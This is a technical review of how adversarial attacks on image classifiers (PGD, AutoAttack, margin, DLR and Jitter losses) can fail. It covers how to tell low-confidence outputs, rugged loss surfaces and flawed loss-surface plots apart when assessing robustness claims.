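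Even then, the correct corner has the higher loss, 0.99 compared with 0.85. The attack succeeds because it starts where the gradient points towards the adversarial corner, and a perfect search would have failed. (With a multiplier of 25, the adversarial corner has the highest loss.)

Restarts can also succeed by chance. Every run ends at a corner the network classifies correctly, but the network misclassifies 7% of the points in the ball. If the attack checks the label at its starting points, 20 random starts include an adversarial example 77% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a random point is much less likely to be adversarial, but a run can still pass through an adversarial region before it ends at a correctly classified point. A better search can therefore overcome a low-confidence failure even when the loss surface is perfectly smooth.

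The margin loss also has two peaks in this ball, while cross-entropy has one, because class 1 is the highest-scoring wrong class near the correct corner. With very short steps, the margin attack ends at that corner from about 0.3% of random starting points.

### Aiming at each wrong class in turn

A multi-targeted attack avoids the extra peak by choosing one wrong class $t$ for each restart and maximising $z_t - z_y$. In a linear network, each of these differences is a tilted plane, so following the gradient from anywhere in the ball leads to the plane's highest point in the ball. The margin loss takes the largest of these planes at each point, so its surface has creases and can have several peaks.

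Gowal and colleagues measured the effect on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD on the margin loss with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class was reachable. The multi-targeted attack always succeeded, and they proved that it always will on linear networks if it has a restart for every wrong class. Their guarantee does not cover deep networks, and they constructed cases where ordinary PGD does better.

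These classifiers are as smooth as a classifier can be, and a perfect search on the margin loss would have found every adversarial example. Changing the loss helped only because it made the search easier. An attack's success after a change of loss is therefore weak evidence for the low-confidence account unless something else rules out an easier search as the explanation.

Robey and colleagues used the same idea in an attack called BETA, which finds a perturbation for each wrong class and keeps the one with the largest margin. It matched AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds a constructed case with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ in which the perturbed input that maximizes cross-entropy is still classified correctly, but BETA finds the adversarial example.

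Croce and Hein also made a targeted version of DLR:

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - (z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})/2}$$

They aimed it at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. Their results on four variants of adversarial training help separate the explanations. All figures are robust accuracy under APGD on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
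|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Feature Scattering | 64.42% | 48.96% | 37.29% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.64% | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 50.12% | 50.26% | 41.74% |

The fall from cross-entropy to DLR could come from low-confidence outputs or from an easier loss surface. The further fall of 8 to 13 points from DLR to targeted DLR can't come from low-confidence outputs, because untargeted DLR is already positive exactly when the label is wrong. The untargeted search must have missed adversarial examples that the targeted search found. Extra attempts may explain some of each fall, since the cross-entropy attack ran once per image, the DLR attack five times and the targeted attack nine times.

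### The Jitter loss and two unconfident networks

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, designed a loss for networks whose logits are unusually large or small. The Jitter loss first rescales the logits so that the largest in absolute value is always $\alpha$, which they set to 10:

$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right), \qquad L = \big\|\hat{z} + \text{noise} - Y\big\|_2$$

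$Y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the loss measures how far the output is from a fully confident, correct one. The random noise makes the attack explore more classes. (Once the attack has succeeded, it also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation, which leads to smaller perturbations.)

With APGD as the search throughout, Jitter beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 networks they tested. The median improvement over the best of the other three was only about half a point. The four networks with unusual logits, confidence or gradients are more informative:

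| Training method | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter | Jitter, 5 restarts, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% | 54.10% |
| Manifold regularisation | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% | 1.03% |
| Hidden-space restriction | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Max-margin adversarial training | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% | 43.62% |

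Hidden-space restriction produces very large logits, and attacks can break the network with any loss that avoids saturation. Hypersphere embedding and manifold regularisation both produce networks that never give any class a probability above 0.51 on clean images, but attacks fail against the two kinds of network in different ways.

On the hypersphere network, the margin loss accounts for most of the total improvement, and giving DLR five restarts and twice the steps lowers accuracy by only another 0.3 points, as the low-confidence explanation predicts.

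On the manifold network, the attack gains less than 5 points from the margin loss. It gains 34 from rescaling the logits while keeping cross-entropy, and nearly 11 more from adding noise to the rescaled loss. If the only problem had been that cross-entropy was highest at spread-out outputs, the margin loss should have worked about as well as rescaling. A longer search also lowers accuracy under DLR from 21.33% to 12.43%. Low confidence evidently occurs together with a loss surface that is hard to climb, and the experiment can't show how much each contributes. The losses that Yu and colleagues designed to counter rounding errors are ambiguous in the same way, because they also rescale the logits.

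Jitter's noise may help it find directions that an attack following the steepest slope would miss. On the max-margin network, Schwinn and colleagues moved images in a straight line towards each attack's final point and tracked the margin loss. With cross-entropy, the loss rose from the start and on average crossed zero 42% of the way along. With Jitter, it stayed level at first and crossed zero at 63%, so Jitter's directions look useless from the clean image.

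### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, explain how a gradient can lead an attack the wrong way without being noisy or small. The gradient of the margin loss has two parts:

$$\nabla L_{\text{margin}} = \nabla z_{\max} + \nabla(-z_y)$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest wrong logit. Suppose that raising a pixel lowers the true class's logit by 3 per unit and the wrong class's logit by 1. The logit gap shrinks by 2 per unit, so the attack raises the pixel. If the true logit soon stops falling, the attack gets stuck, although lowering the pixel might have raised the wrong logit far enough to change the label. Gradients are imbalanced when one part outweighs the other and sends the attack in a worse direction.

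To measure this, Ma and colleagues take the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs. Among these, they add up the size of the combined gradient over the pixels where $\nabla z_{\max}$ is larger, and separately over those where $\nabla(-z_y)$ is larger. The gradient imbalance ratio is the larger sum divided by the smaller. The ratio can't predict how much an attack overestimates robustness, partly because it changes as the attack proceeds.

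For the first 20 of its 100 steps, the margin decomposition attack maximises only one term of the margin loss, either $z_{\max}$ or $-z_y$, switching terms from one restart to the next. For the remaining 80 steps, it maximises the full margin loss.

On six of the 17 CIFAR-10 defences tested, the attack lowered robust accuracy by over 2 points more than the best of four other untargeted attacks. The largest differences were 6.4 points for sensible adversarial training, 5.8 for adversarial interpolation and 5.3 for bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs the labels as well as the images. The other three defences were Feature Scattering, max-margin training and a method that regularises the input gradients. The advantage mostly disappeared when compared with targeted attacks. A multi-targeted version gained at most 1.5 points, and replacing two of AutoAttack's components with decomposition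 attacks gained at most 0.4. Trying every target class therefore overcomes most of the gradient imbalance.

Label smoothing appears to be one cause. It encourages equal logits for all the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues argue that this shrinks the gradients of those logits and lets $-z_y$ dominate. Adding smoothing to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. A network trained with smoothing alone kept 10.86% accuracy under PGD and none under margin decomposition.

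They also tried most of the changes in search that should defeat a rugged surface, on networks trained with adversarial interpolation, Feature Scattering and sensible adversarial training:

- Running PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points.
- Examples transferred from ordinary networks succeeded only about 10% of the time.
- Sampling 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images that PGD had failed on produced no adversarial examples.
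- Estimating slopes from finite differences worked slightly less well than PGD.

They then gave the finite-difference attack the two-stage loss and left its search budget unchanged. Its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on Feature Scattering, and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible adversarial training. This test isolates the effect of the loss better than the comparison with PGD does, because margin decomposition also uses larger initial steps, which Ma and colleagues found improved the attack.

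Changing the loss worked where changing the search had failed, which points to low-confidence outputs according to the table of predictions. But on the same three networks, an attack using the ordinary margin loss did no better than PGD, leaving accuracy at 73.12%, 69.56% and 60.68%, compared with 73.05%, 69.35% and 60.61% for PGD. Low confidence therefore can't be the full explanation. These loss surfaces seem to slope the wrong way over long distances without being rugged. In one example from the adversarial interpolation network, the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowered the true logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction.

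This also weakens the evidence that Feature Scattering on CIFAR-100 provides for the low-confidence account. Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered accuracy there from 44.8% to 3.0%. Naseer and colleagues found that 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 24.6% with the margin loss, compared with 42.0% with cross-entropy. A perfect search on the margin loss would therefore have found at least 21 percentage points of DLR's gain that PGD missed.

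### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

AutoAttack's four attacks differ in both loss and search, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them.

| Component | Loss | Search | Failures it can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Cross-entropy | Gradient steps that shrink when progress stalls | A badly chosen step size |
| APGD-T | Targeted DLR, nine classes | The same | Spread-out outputs, saturated outputs, a gradient that leads towards the wrong rival |
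| FAB-T | Difference between two logits, nine classes | Steps towards the decision boundary, even outside the ball | Saturated outputs, obstacles inside the ball |
| Square Attack | Margin loss | Random changes to square patches | Rugged surfaces, missing gradients |

APGD explores the ball first and refines its best result later. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, long enough to cross the ball. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

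At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. After crossing the boundary, FAB tries to shrink the perturbation. Ma and colleagues found that FAB's early steps outside the ball of allowed perturbations helped against imbalanced gradients.

In tests on 49 networks, Croce and Hein recorded how far each component attack fell short of the best one. The worst shortfall was 89 percentage points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and less than 12 for APGD-T. The 89-point shortfall occurred on a network with 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-T. Untargeted DLR lowered that network's accuracy to 0.49%, so changing the loss was enough without trying each target class.

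Cross-entropy is still useful. In a separate test on nine randomised defences, APGD-CE lowered accuracy more than APGD with untargeted DLR did on all nine, by up to 5 points.

### What gaps between the components show

The gap between APGD-CE and APGD with DLR comes mainly from the loss. Square Attack and APGD with DLR both use a margin-type loss, so comparing them is a better test of the search. The gap between APGD-CE and Square Attack is harder to interpret because both the loss and the search differ. On Feature Scattering, for example, Square Attack left 59.12% accuracy and APGD-CE left 64.42%. This gap does not by itself show that the loss surface is rugged, because APGD-T, which uses gradients, lowered accuracy to 37.29%. On the k-winners-take-all network, by contrast, Square Attack left lower accuracy than every gradient attack.

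Square Attack usually does less damage than the gradient attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports this order for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and treats it as expected. The order is evidence against the kind of failure seen with k-winners-take-all, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy worked well. On the network with sensible adversarial training, accuracy was 61.30% under Square Attack and 56.64% under APGD-CE, but only 35.93% under APGD-T.

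*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which tested defences meant to protect training data, reports an extreme gap in the usual direction, with gradient-based attacks far stronger than a gradient-free one. A ResNet-152 trained with one such defence, MID, on FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, had 95.0% clean accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.031$, its accuracy was 88.8% under Square Attack, 16.9% under FAB-T, and 0.9% under each of APGD-CE and APGD-T. No image was classified correctly under all four attacks. Without the defence, accuracy under Square Attack was 0.2%. MID therefore made random search much less effective while leaving the gradient useful, and an evaluator who ran only a gradient-free attack would have called the network robust.

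Some recent evaluations omit some of the attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB because it was much less effective on the networks under test, and cut the other gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40. Its accuracies were about half a point higher than those on the public leaderboard. That error is small, but FAB can matter on other networks. On one network with bilateral adversarial training, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 31.19% under FAB-T, 33.61% under APGD-T and 29.35% under the full set of attacks, so FAB-T found adversarial examples that APGD-T missed, and the other attacks found some that FAB-T missed.

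*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) reports results for both APGD-CE and the full AutoAttack to see how networks respond to different attacks. A large gap between the two results would show that APGD-CE had missed adversarial examples, but not whether its loss or its search was responsible.

Running several gradient attacks with the same loss adds little evidence of robustness. On the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues studied, PGD and a version with momentum failed with cross-entropy loss, just as APGD had. The momentum attack left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy even at $\varepsilon = 255/255$. The three results were not independent confirmation because all three attacks relied on the same useless gradient.

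Evaluators also need to compare components by how many labels they change, not by the average loss they reach. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR can all rank networks in the opposite order to their robust accuracy. For example, a network that classifies every attacked image correctly with a logit gap of 0.01 has an average margin loss of −0.01. A network that misclassifies 99 of 100 attacked images by 0.001 and gets the last one right with a gap of 10 has an average of about −0.1, which looks safer, although its robust accuracy is 1%. The margin loss is reliable for deciding whether a single image has an adversarial example, but its average over many images does not measure robustness.

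Naseer and colleagues added guidance from a second network to an attack based on each of the four components, which almost closed the gaps between the attacks' results. For Feature Scattering on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 40.84–64.2% under the original attacks and 38.9–42.7% under the guided ones. On CIFAR-100, the range shrank from 3.0–44.8% to 0.7–1.0%. Most of the original differences therefore came from weaknesses in the attacks.

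## What gradient measurements, entropy and loss-surface plots can show

An evaluator can take measurements during a failed attack without running new ones. If the loss surface is rugged, the gradient should change direction from step to step. If it is flat, the gradient should be small. If the attack ended in a low-confidence region, the output should have high entropy. Zou and colleagues found all three in a single network, so the measurements don't by themselves identify the cause.

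### Three symptoms in one network

Zou and colleagues compared their six-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, trained by reinforcement learning, with a network of the same design that had ordinary training. Each attack ran 250 steps of PGD, with a step length of 0.3 in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 7.0. At each step they recorded the length of the gradient and its cosine similarity to the previous gradient, which is negative when the gradient has turned by more than 90 degrees.

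| Measurement | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| Gradient length on clean images | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Gradient length during the attack | about 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Cosine between successive gradients | about 0.8 | about −0.2 |
| Output entropy under attack | lower | higher |

The gradients had similar lengths on clean images, so the difference arose during the attack. The attack's failures probably caused part of it. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient add up to one minus the true class's probability, so they are large once an attack has fooled the network. If every fooled image had full weight and every other image had none, the gradients would be about twice as long on the ordinary network, because PGD fooled 95% of its images and only 44% of the other network's. The measured ratio is six, so the outcome of the attack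 explains only part of the difference.

### PGD missed most of the adversarial examples

Zou and colleagues report that the advantage of reinforcement learning nearly disappears under AutoAttack. Under APGD-CE, AutoAttack's cross-entropy component, the network trained with reinforcement learning had 16.71% accuracy, compared with 15.42% for the ordinary network. However, the two tests probably used different limits on the perturbation.

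The paper gives AutoAttack's limit on CIFAR-10 as 7.0 without naming a norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that limit would allow any change to the image. In the $\ell_2$ norm, APGD-CE would have left the ordinary network with three times the accuracy that plain PGD did, which seems unlikely. The AutoAttack results resemble those for PGD in an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255, where the two networks had 15.76% and 13.35% accuracy, so AutoAttack probably used that limit too.

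If so, the fall from 55.77% to 16.71% comes from a change of norm as well as a change of attack. A fairer comparison is still possible, because some of the balls lie inside others. Over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of at most 8/255 per value has an $\ell_2$ length of at most

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

The whole $\ell_\infty$ ball therefore fits inside an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 2.0, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 16/255 fits inside one of radius 3.5.

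| PGD limit | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 (inside the ball above) | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| $\ell_2$, 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 (inside the ball above) | 0.29% | 4.18% |

Every adversarial example in the smaller ball is also in the larger one, so at an $\ell_2$ limit of 3.5 the reinforcement-trained network's true robust accuracy is at most 4.18%, and PGD overstated it by at least 61 percentage points. Transferred examples also suggest that PGD overstated the network's robustness. When Zou and colleagues made adversarial examples on the ordinary network at the original limit of 7.0, the reinforcement-trained network classified only 8.29% of them correctly.

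Plain PGD with sign steps had thus removed most of the advantage without AutoAttack's better search or other losses. Zou and colleagues explain that the sign step discards the gradient's length, but their $\ell_2$ step does too, because it divides the gradient by its length. Only the sign step also discards the relative sizes of the gradient's values. An $\ell_2$ step mostly changes the few pixels with the largest gradient values, which could make it more sensitive to noise in those values.

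The attack software is another possible cause. Zou and colleagues ran PGD in CleverHans, one of the four libraries where Pintor and colleagues found that PGD discards adversarial examples from earlier steps. On a network where the gradient keeps reversing, the predicted label could flip and then flip back before the attack ends. The $\ell_2$ attack also did badly on some ordinary networks. It left a ResNet-18 with 46.08% accuracy, or 67.61% if the network was pretrained. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, but PGD reduced accuracy to zero on the undefended ResNet-18 that Ma, Fu and colleagues tested.

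Zou and colleagues report accuracy under Square Attack of 11.96% for the reinforcement-trained network and 11.6% for the ordinary one. These figures are probably the accuracy left after all four of AutoAttack's attacks, not after Square Attack alone. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to fool, and reports the accuracy left after each. The figures for FAB-T also equal those for APGD-T in all twelve rows of the paper's results, which would be very unlikely if the attacks had run separately. On this reading, Square Attack fooled a further 1.8% of images on the reinforcement-trained network and 2.0% on the ordinary one. If the loss surface had been too rugged for the earlier gradient attacks, Square Attack should have fooled more images.

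Zou and colleagues also trained a network with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It did worse than the network trained with reinforcement learning alone under $\ell_2$ PGD (48.63% compared with 55.77%) but much better under the full AutoAttack suite (32.41% compared with 11.96%), so an evaluator who relied on PGD would have picked the less robust network.

### A surface that is both flat and unstable

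Zou and colleagues describe the reinforcement-trained network's loss surface as flatter, yet with less stable gradient directions. Flatness and ruggedness sound like opposites, but both descriptions can be true. If two successive gradients have the same length $G$ and a cosine similarity of $c$, the difference between them has length

$$G\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

With the averages above, the gradient changes by about 0.38 per step on the ordinary network and 0.15 on the reinforcement-trained one. In absolute terms, the second surface bends less. Relative to the gradient's length, however, the change is 0.63 on the ordinary network and 1.55 on the other. (Averages over many images only approximate what happens on any one of them.)

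The relative change matters for PGD because its steps don't depend on the gradient's length. Unstable direction is therefore a better explanation for PGD's failure, unless many gradients were so small that rounding affected them. There could be many such gradients even with an average length of 0.1.

### The bound on attack progress

Zou and colleagues support their explanation with an upper limit on how much PGD can raise the loss. Suppose each step has a length of at most $\alpha$, $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and the gradient changes by at most $L_J$ per unit of distance. One step can then raise the loss $J$ by at most $\alpha\|g_t\|$ plus a correction for curvature. Adding up $\tau$ steps gives

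$$J(x_\tau) - J(x_0) \le \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \|g_t\| + \frac{L_J\,\alpha^2}{2}\,\tau$$

Smaller gradients lower the limit on how much the loss can rise, but the limit is still too high to explain why the attack fails. With 250 steps of 0.3 and an average gradient length of 0.1, the first term alone allows a rise of 7.5, far above the 2.30 that guarantees a wrong label. The second term raises the limit further, and by more on a surface that bends more, so the inequality doesn't account for how ruggedness slows an attack.

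A second result limits how far the logit gap can fall. If the gap changes by at most $L_m$ per unit of distance, it can fall by at most $L_m$ times the distance between the attack's current point and the clean image. For steps of length $\ell_t$ in directions $u_t$, the squared distance is

$$\|x_\tau - x_0\|^2 = \sum_t \ell_t^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \ell_i \ell_j \langle u_i, u_j\rangle$$

PGD probably travelled far enough from the clean image, but in the wrong directions. When the gradient is unstable, some movement is lost because steps in opposing directions cancel rather than add up. But 250 steps of 0.3 in unrelated directions would still carry the attack about $0.3\sqrt{250} \approx 4.7$ from the clean image, or somewhat less if successive steps partly reverse. That is more than twice the 1.74 that was enough to fool the network on most images.

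### Is high entropy a cause or an effect?

Zou and colleagues attribute high entropy to poor gradients. In their example, the attack on the reinforcement-trained network ends with an output such as (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), while a successful attack on an ordinary network ends with one like (0.01, 0.01, 0.98).

In the low-confidence account, the spread-out output comes first and leads to the gradient measurements. If the ball contains a smooth hill in the loss, and the output at the top is spread out but correct, PGD climbs the hill without difficulty. The gradient becomes short near the top, but the steps have a fixed length, so the attack steps over the top, where the gradient points the other way, and then steps back. An evaluator would record high entropy, a short gradient and a negative cosine between successive gradients, even though the surface was smooth and the search had found the highest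 loss.

The training method alone doesn't show whether the network's outputs are low-confidence. Half the time, the network sampled a label completely at random, and it learned only when the sampled label was correct. On average, this is the same as cross-entropy training with each image weighted by the chance of sampling its true label. For CIFAR-10, this weight is 0.55 when the network gives the true class a probability of 1, and 0.05 when it gives the true class a probability of 0. Unlike label smoothing, the method doesn't set a target below full confidence, but the network learns little from images it gets wrong and could remain unsure about them.

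At least 61% of test images survived $\ell_2$ PGD at a limit of 3.5 even though $\ell_\infty$ PGD had found an adversarial example in the same ball. An evaluator could use the existing networks to distinguish between the two explanations by comparing, for each of these images, the cross-entropy at the points where the two attacks ended.

- If the adversarial example has the higher loss, the $\ell_2$ search failed to find it, and the high entropy at its end point doesn't explain the failure.
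- If the correctly classified point has the higher loss, cross-entropy favoured the wrong point, as the low-confidence account predicts. A still higher loss might exist elsewhere in the ball.

A second run could start at the adversarial example and keep maximising cross-entropy in small steps. If the loss rose while the label returned to the correct class, maximising the surrogate loss would be moving the attack away from misclassified inputs. If the label stayed wrong, the original attack had probably failed to reach that part of the ball.

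The published results already favour a failed search as the explanation. The $\ell_\infty$ attack and APGD-CE both used cross-entropy and succeeded on most images, so PGD didn't need a new surrogate loss to succeed. Adding AutoAttack's targeted loss lowered accuracy by only another 3.0 points on the reinforcement-trained network and 1.8 on the ordinary one, so low confidence can explain little of the resistance. However, the larger $\ell_2$ ball could contain an input with a spread-out output and a high loss that the smaller $\ell_\infty$ ball excludes. Comparing the losses of correct outputs and adversarial examples would settle this. If an adversarial example has a loss above 2.30, no correct output can have a higher one.

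### Short gradients and unsteady gradients in other networks

A short gradient can also come from high confidence. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared images where FGSM succeeded with images where it failed, on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. The average gradient length was 2.0686 for the successes and 0.0339 for the failures. The failures had large logit gaps and losses near zero. Adversarial examples made without access to the network's gradient fooled it more often than FGSM did, so many of the images where FGSM failed were still vulnerable. Gradient length therefore doesn't show whether the output is saturated, the input is at a peak in the loss, or the region around it is safe.

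The direction of the gradient is no more conclusive. From the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks, Durgule also concluded that the shape of an attack's path is not a measure of robustness. The table adds their accuracy at the smaller attack limit:

| Measurement | Trained with 0.1 | Trained with 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 72.98% | 75.26% |
| Accuracy under PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 8.35% | 68.24% |
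| First-step cosine, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.758 | 0.198 |

The networks' average losses at the end of a 20-step attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ were also close, at 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule contrasts these losses with the gap of nearly 60 points in robust accuracy, but that gap appears at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At 0.1, where both loss and accuracy were measured, the networks were similar on both. The loss curves therefore don't show that networks with similar losses can differ greatly in robustness to the same attack.

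The paper's summary also describes the gradient alignment as similar, although the cosines are far apart. The difference supports Durgule's conclusion better, because two networks with nearly equal robust accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$ had very different cosines. Low cosines accompanied a false result in the reinforcement-trained network, and they may accompany real robustness here, though PGD was the only attack used to test it.

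Durgule found that the number of steps before the label flips separated the networks most clearly. This is unsurprising, because the share of images whose labels never flip is the robust accuracy for a single run. The step count can show how quickly an attack succeeds, but not why it failed on the remaining images.

Pintor and colleagues turned such measurements into six automatic checks. One flags gradients that are zero or can't be computed. Another samples 100 random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 of the input and gives a warning if the loss changes by at least 10% on average. A third gives a warning if the best loss was still improving noticeably in the attack's last ten steps. The other three detect adversarial examples that the attack discarded, examples that fool a substitute model but not the real one, and attacks that fail even with no limit on the perturbation.

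These checks can help find flat surfaces, very rugged surfaces and unfinished searches, but they can miss low-confidence failures. On the one-layer network that Xia and colleagues built, none of the six checks would raise a warning, because the attack converges smoothly to its correct corner and an attack with no limit would succeed. Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may still succeed when none of the checks finds a problem.

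### How a loss-surface plot is made

An evaluator who plots the loss surface first chooses two directions, $u$ and $v$, in the space of pixel values. The computer then changes the image by different amounts $a$ and $b$ along these directions and calculates

$$L(x + au + bv,\, y)$$

at each point on a grid. The result is a landscape with the clean image at its centre and the loss as its height. It is an exact slice through the surface, so it doesn't distort distances within the slice, but it contains no information about any other direction.

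Papers plot the loss surface along different pairs of directions. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses the gradient and a random direction. *AdaGAT* (Liu et al., 2025) uses an adversarial direction and a random one in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. Pintor and colleagues use the line from an attack's starting point to its end point, plus a second direction chosen to illustrate the failure.

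The first two papers interpret flatter loss-surface plots as evidence of greater robustness. Adversarial training often produces both, but a flatter plot isn't reliable evidence of robustness, because rescaling the logits can flatten it without changing any predicted label. A plot can also look flat because the directions chosen for it miss the steep parts of the surface.

### Two directions among thousands

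In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. The typical cosine between them is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A plot along random directions therefore shows only a small fraction of the slope an attack would follow.

Much of the effect of adversarial perturbations can come from a few directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identified seven such directions in a 784-dimensional space. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay along them took away about two-thirds of the effect, while doing the same with seven random directions took away almost none.

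Measurements in random directions can also miss differences between networks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how sharply the boundary between classes curves near CIFAR-10 images. It curved much more in the directions their attack found than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, but this effect was weaker in random directions. Even a plot along two adversarial directions can mislead. The boundary usually stayed at a similar distance from the image between these directions, but was sometimes much farther away.

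A loss-surface plot can cover very little of the space around an input. Guesmi and Shafique's (2025) defence, *DRIFT*, passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, before classifying it. They train the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. To check for gradient masking, they plotted the loss along only two random directions, up to 3/255 either way. The surface was smooth and almost flat, with a total variation of only 0.00004 to 0.00005, and they took this as evidence that the defence does not rely on masking.

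However, they describe the directions as orthonormal, so each has an $\ell_2$ length of 1. Moving 3/255 along one of them changes the whole image by an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.012. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, which has 150,528 values, that averages less than a hundredth of a brightness level per value. The attacks could change every value by four levels, for an $\ell_2$ length of up to 6.1. The plot therefore extends only about 0.2% of that distance along each axis.

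Any smooth surface looks like a plane at this scale, whatever its shape farther away. An ordinary slope would also produce about this little variation. Guesmi and Shafique measured a median gradient length of 1.67 on one of their networks. Along a random direction, a gradient of that length would change the loss by roughly 0.0001 across the plot. But if the surface were linear and the gradient's values followed a bell curve, a full sign step of 4/255 would raise the loss by about 8.

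They also compared slopes calculated from the gradient with slopes estimated from two nearby loss values. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But for a gradient of length 1.67, the typical slope along a random direction in an image of this size is only about 0.003. The difference is larger than the slope, so this check is weak evidence that the gradients are accurate.

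The plot also removed the effect of randomness, because each point was an average over the same 128 random draws. PGD used far fewer. On a vision transformer at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, accuracy was 57.62% when PGD averaged its gradients over 5 draws, 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20. The attack was still improving at 20 draws, so noisy gradients had kept PGD from finding many adversarial examples even though the plot was smooth. An attacker could remove this noise by averaging the gradients through all four filters.

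### Equal roughness with different robustness

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tried to make plots more objective by measuring the spread of the loss values. They studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove adversarial changes. One compression model, CRDR, has a realism setting. When this is high, the model fills in plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, so that the result looks like a natural photograph.

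The standard deviation of the loss across the plot was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism. Accuracy under 400 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ was 7.68% with low realism and 19.22% with high realism. Clean accuracy was also lower with low realism (46.14%) than with high realism (62.02%), but this accounts for only some of the difference, because the attack left 17% of the clean accuracy intact with low realism and 31% with high realism.

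Räber and colleagues conclude that realism doesn't increase gradient masking. The plots are compatible with this, but they don't rule out masking in either version. Both standard deviations are about six times the undefended classifier's 0.054. But standard deviation doesn't measure only ruggedness, since a perfectly smooth slope that rises by 1.1 across the plot has a standard deviation of 0.32. The plots also show successful attacks, while any masking would matter most on images where attacks failed.

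Their other tests are more informative. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.92% under 400 steps of PGD and 79.22% when random noise replaced the model's gradient, so the real gradient was useless to the attack. A shorter attack, using gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compression, reduced accuracy to 0.98%. For high-realism CRDR, the model's own gradient worked better than the imitation's, leaving 35.88% accuracy instead of 47.62% after ten steps. This is evidence that CRDR's gradient was useful, though an attack that needs no gradient would test this more directly.

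### Plots through a known adversarial example

Plots are more informative when the attack determines their directions. *SORA* (2026) plotted the loss surfaces of networks after catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks still resists them but becomes vulnerable to multi-step attacks. On three image datasets, the loss along the FGSM direction rose to a bump near the clean image and then flattened. Networks with ordinary training showed no such consistent pattern. A single long step can pass over a bump that several shorter steps could find.

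To investigate a particular failed attack, an evaluator can plot the loss and the predicted label on the plane through the clean image, the attack's end point and a known adversarial example, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues did for their handwritten "eight". The plot would show whether the attack ended at a higher or lower loss than the adversarial example. If it ended lower, that proves the search missed a higher loss. If something seems to block the path between the two points, that proves much less, because the attack could have gone around it in any of the thousands of directions outside the plane.
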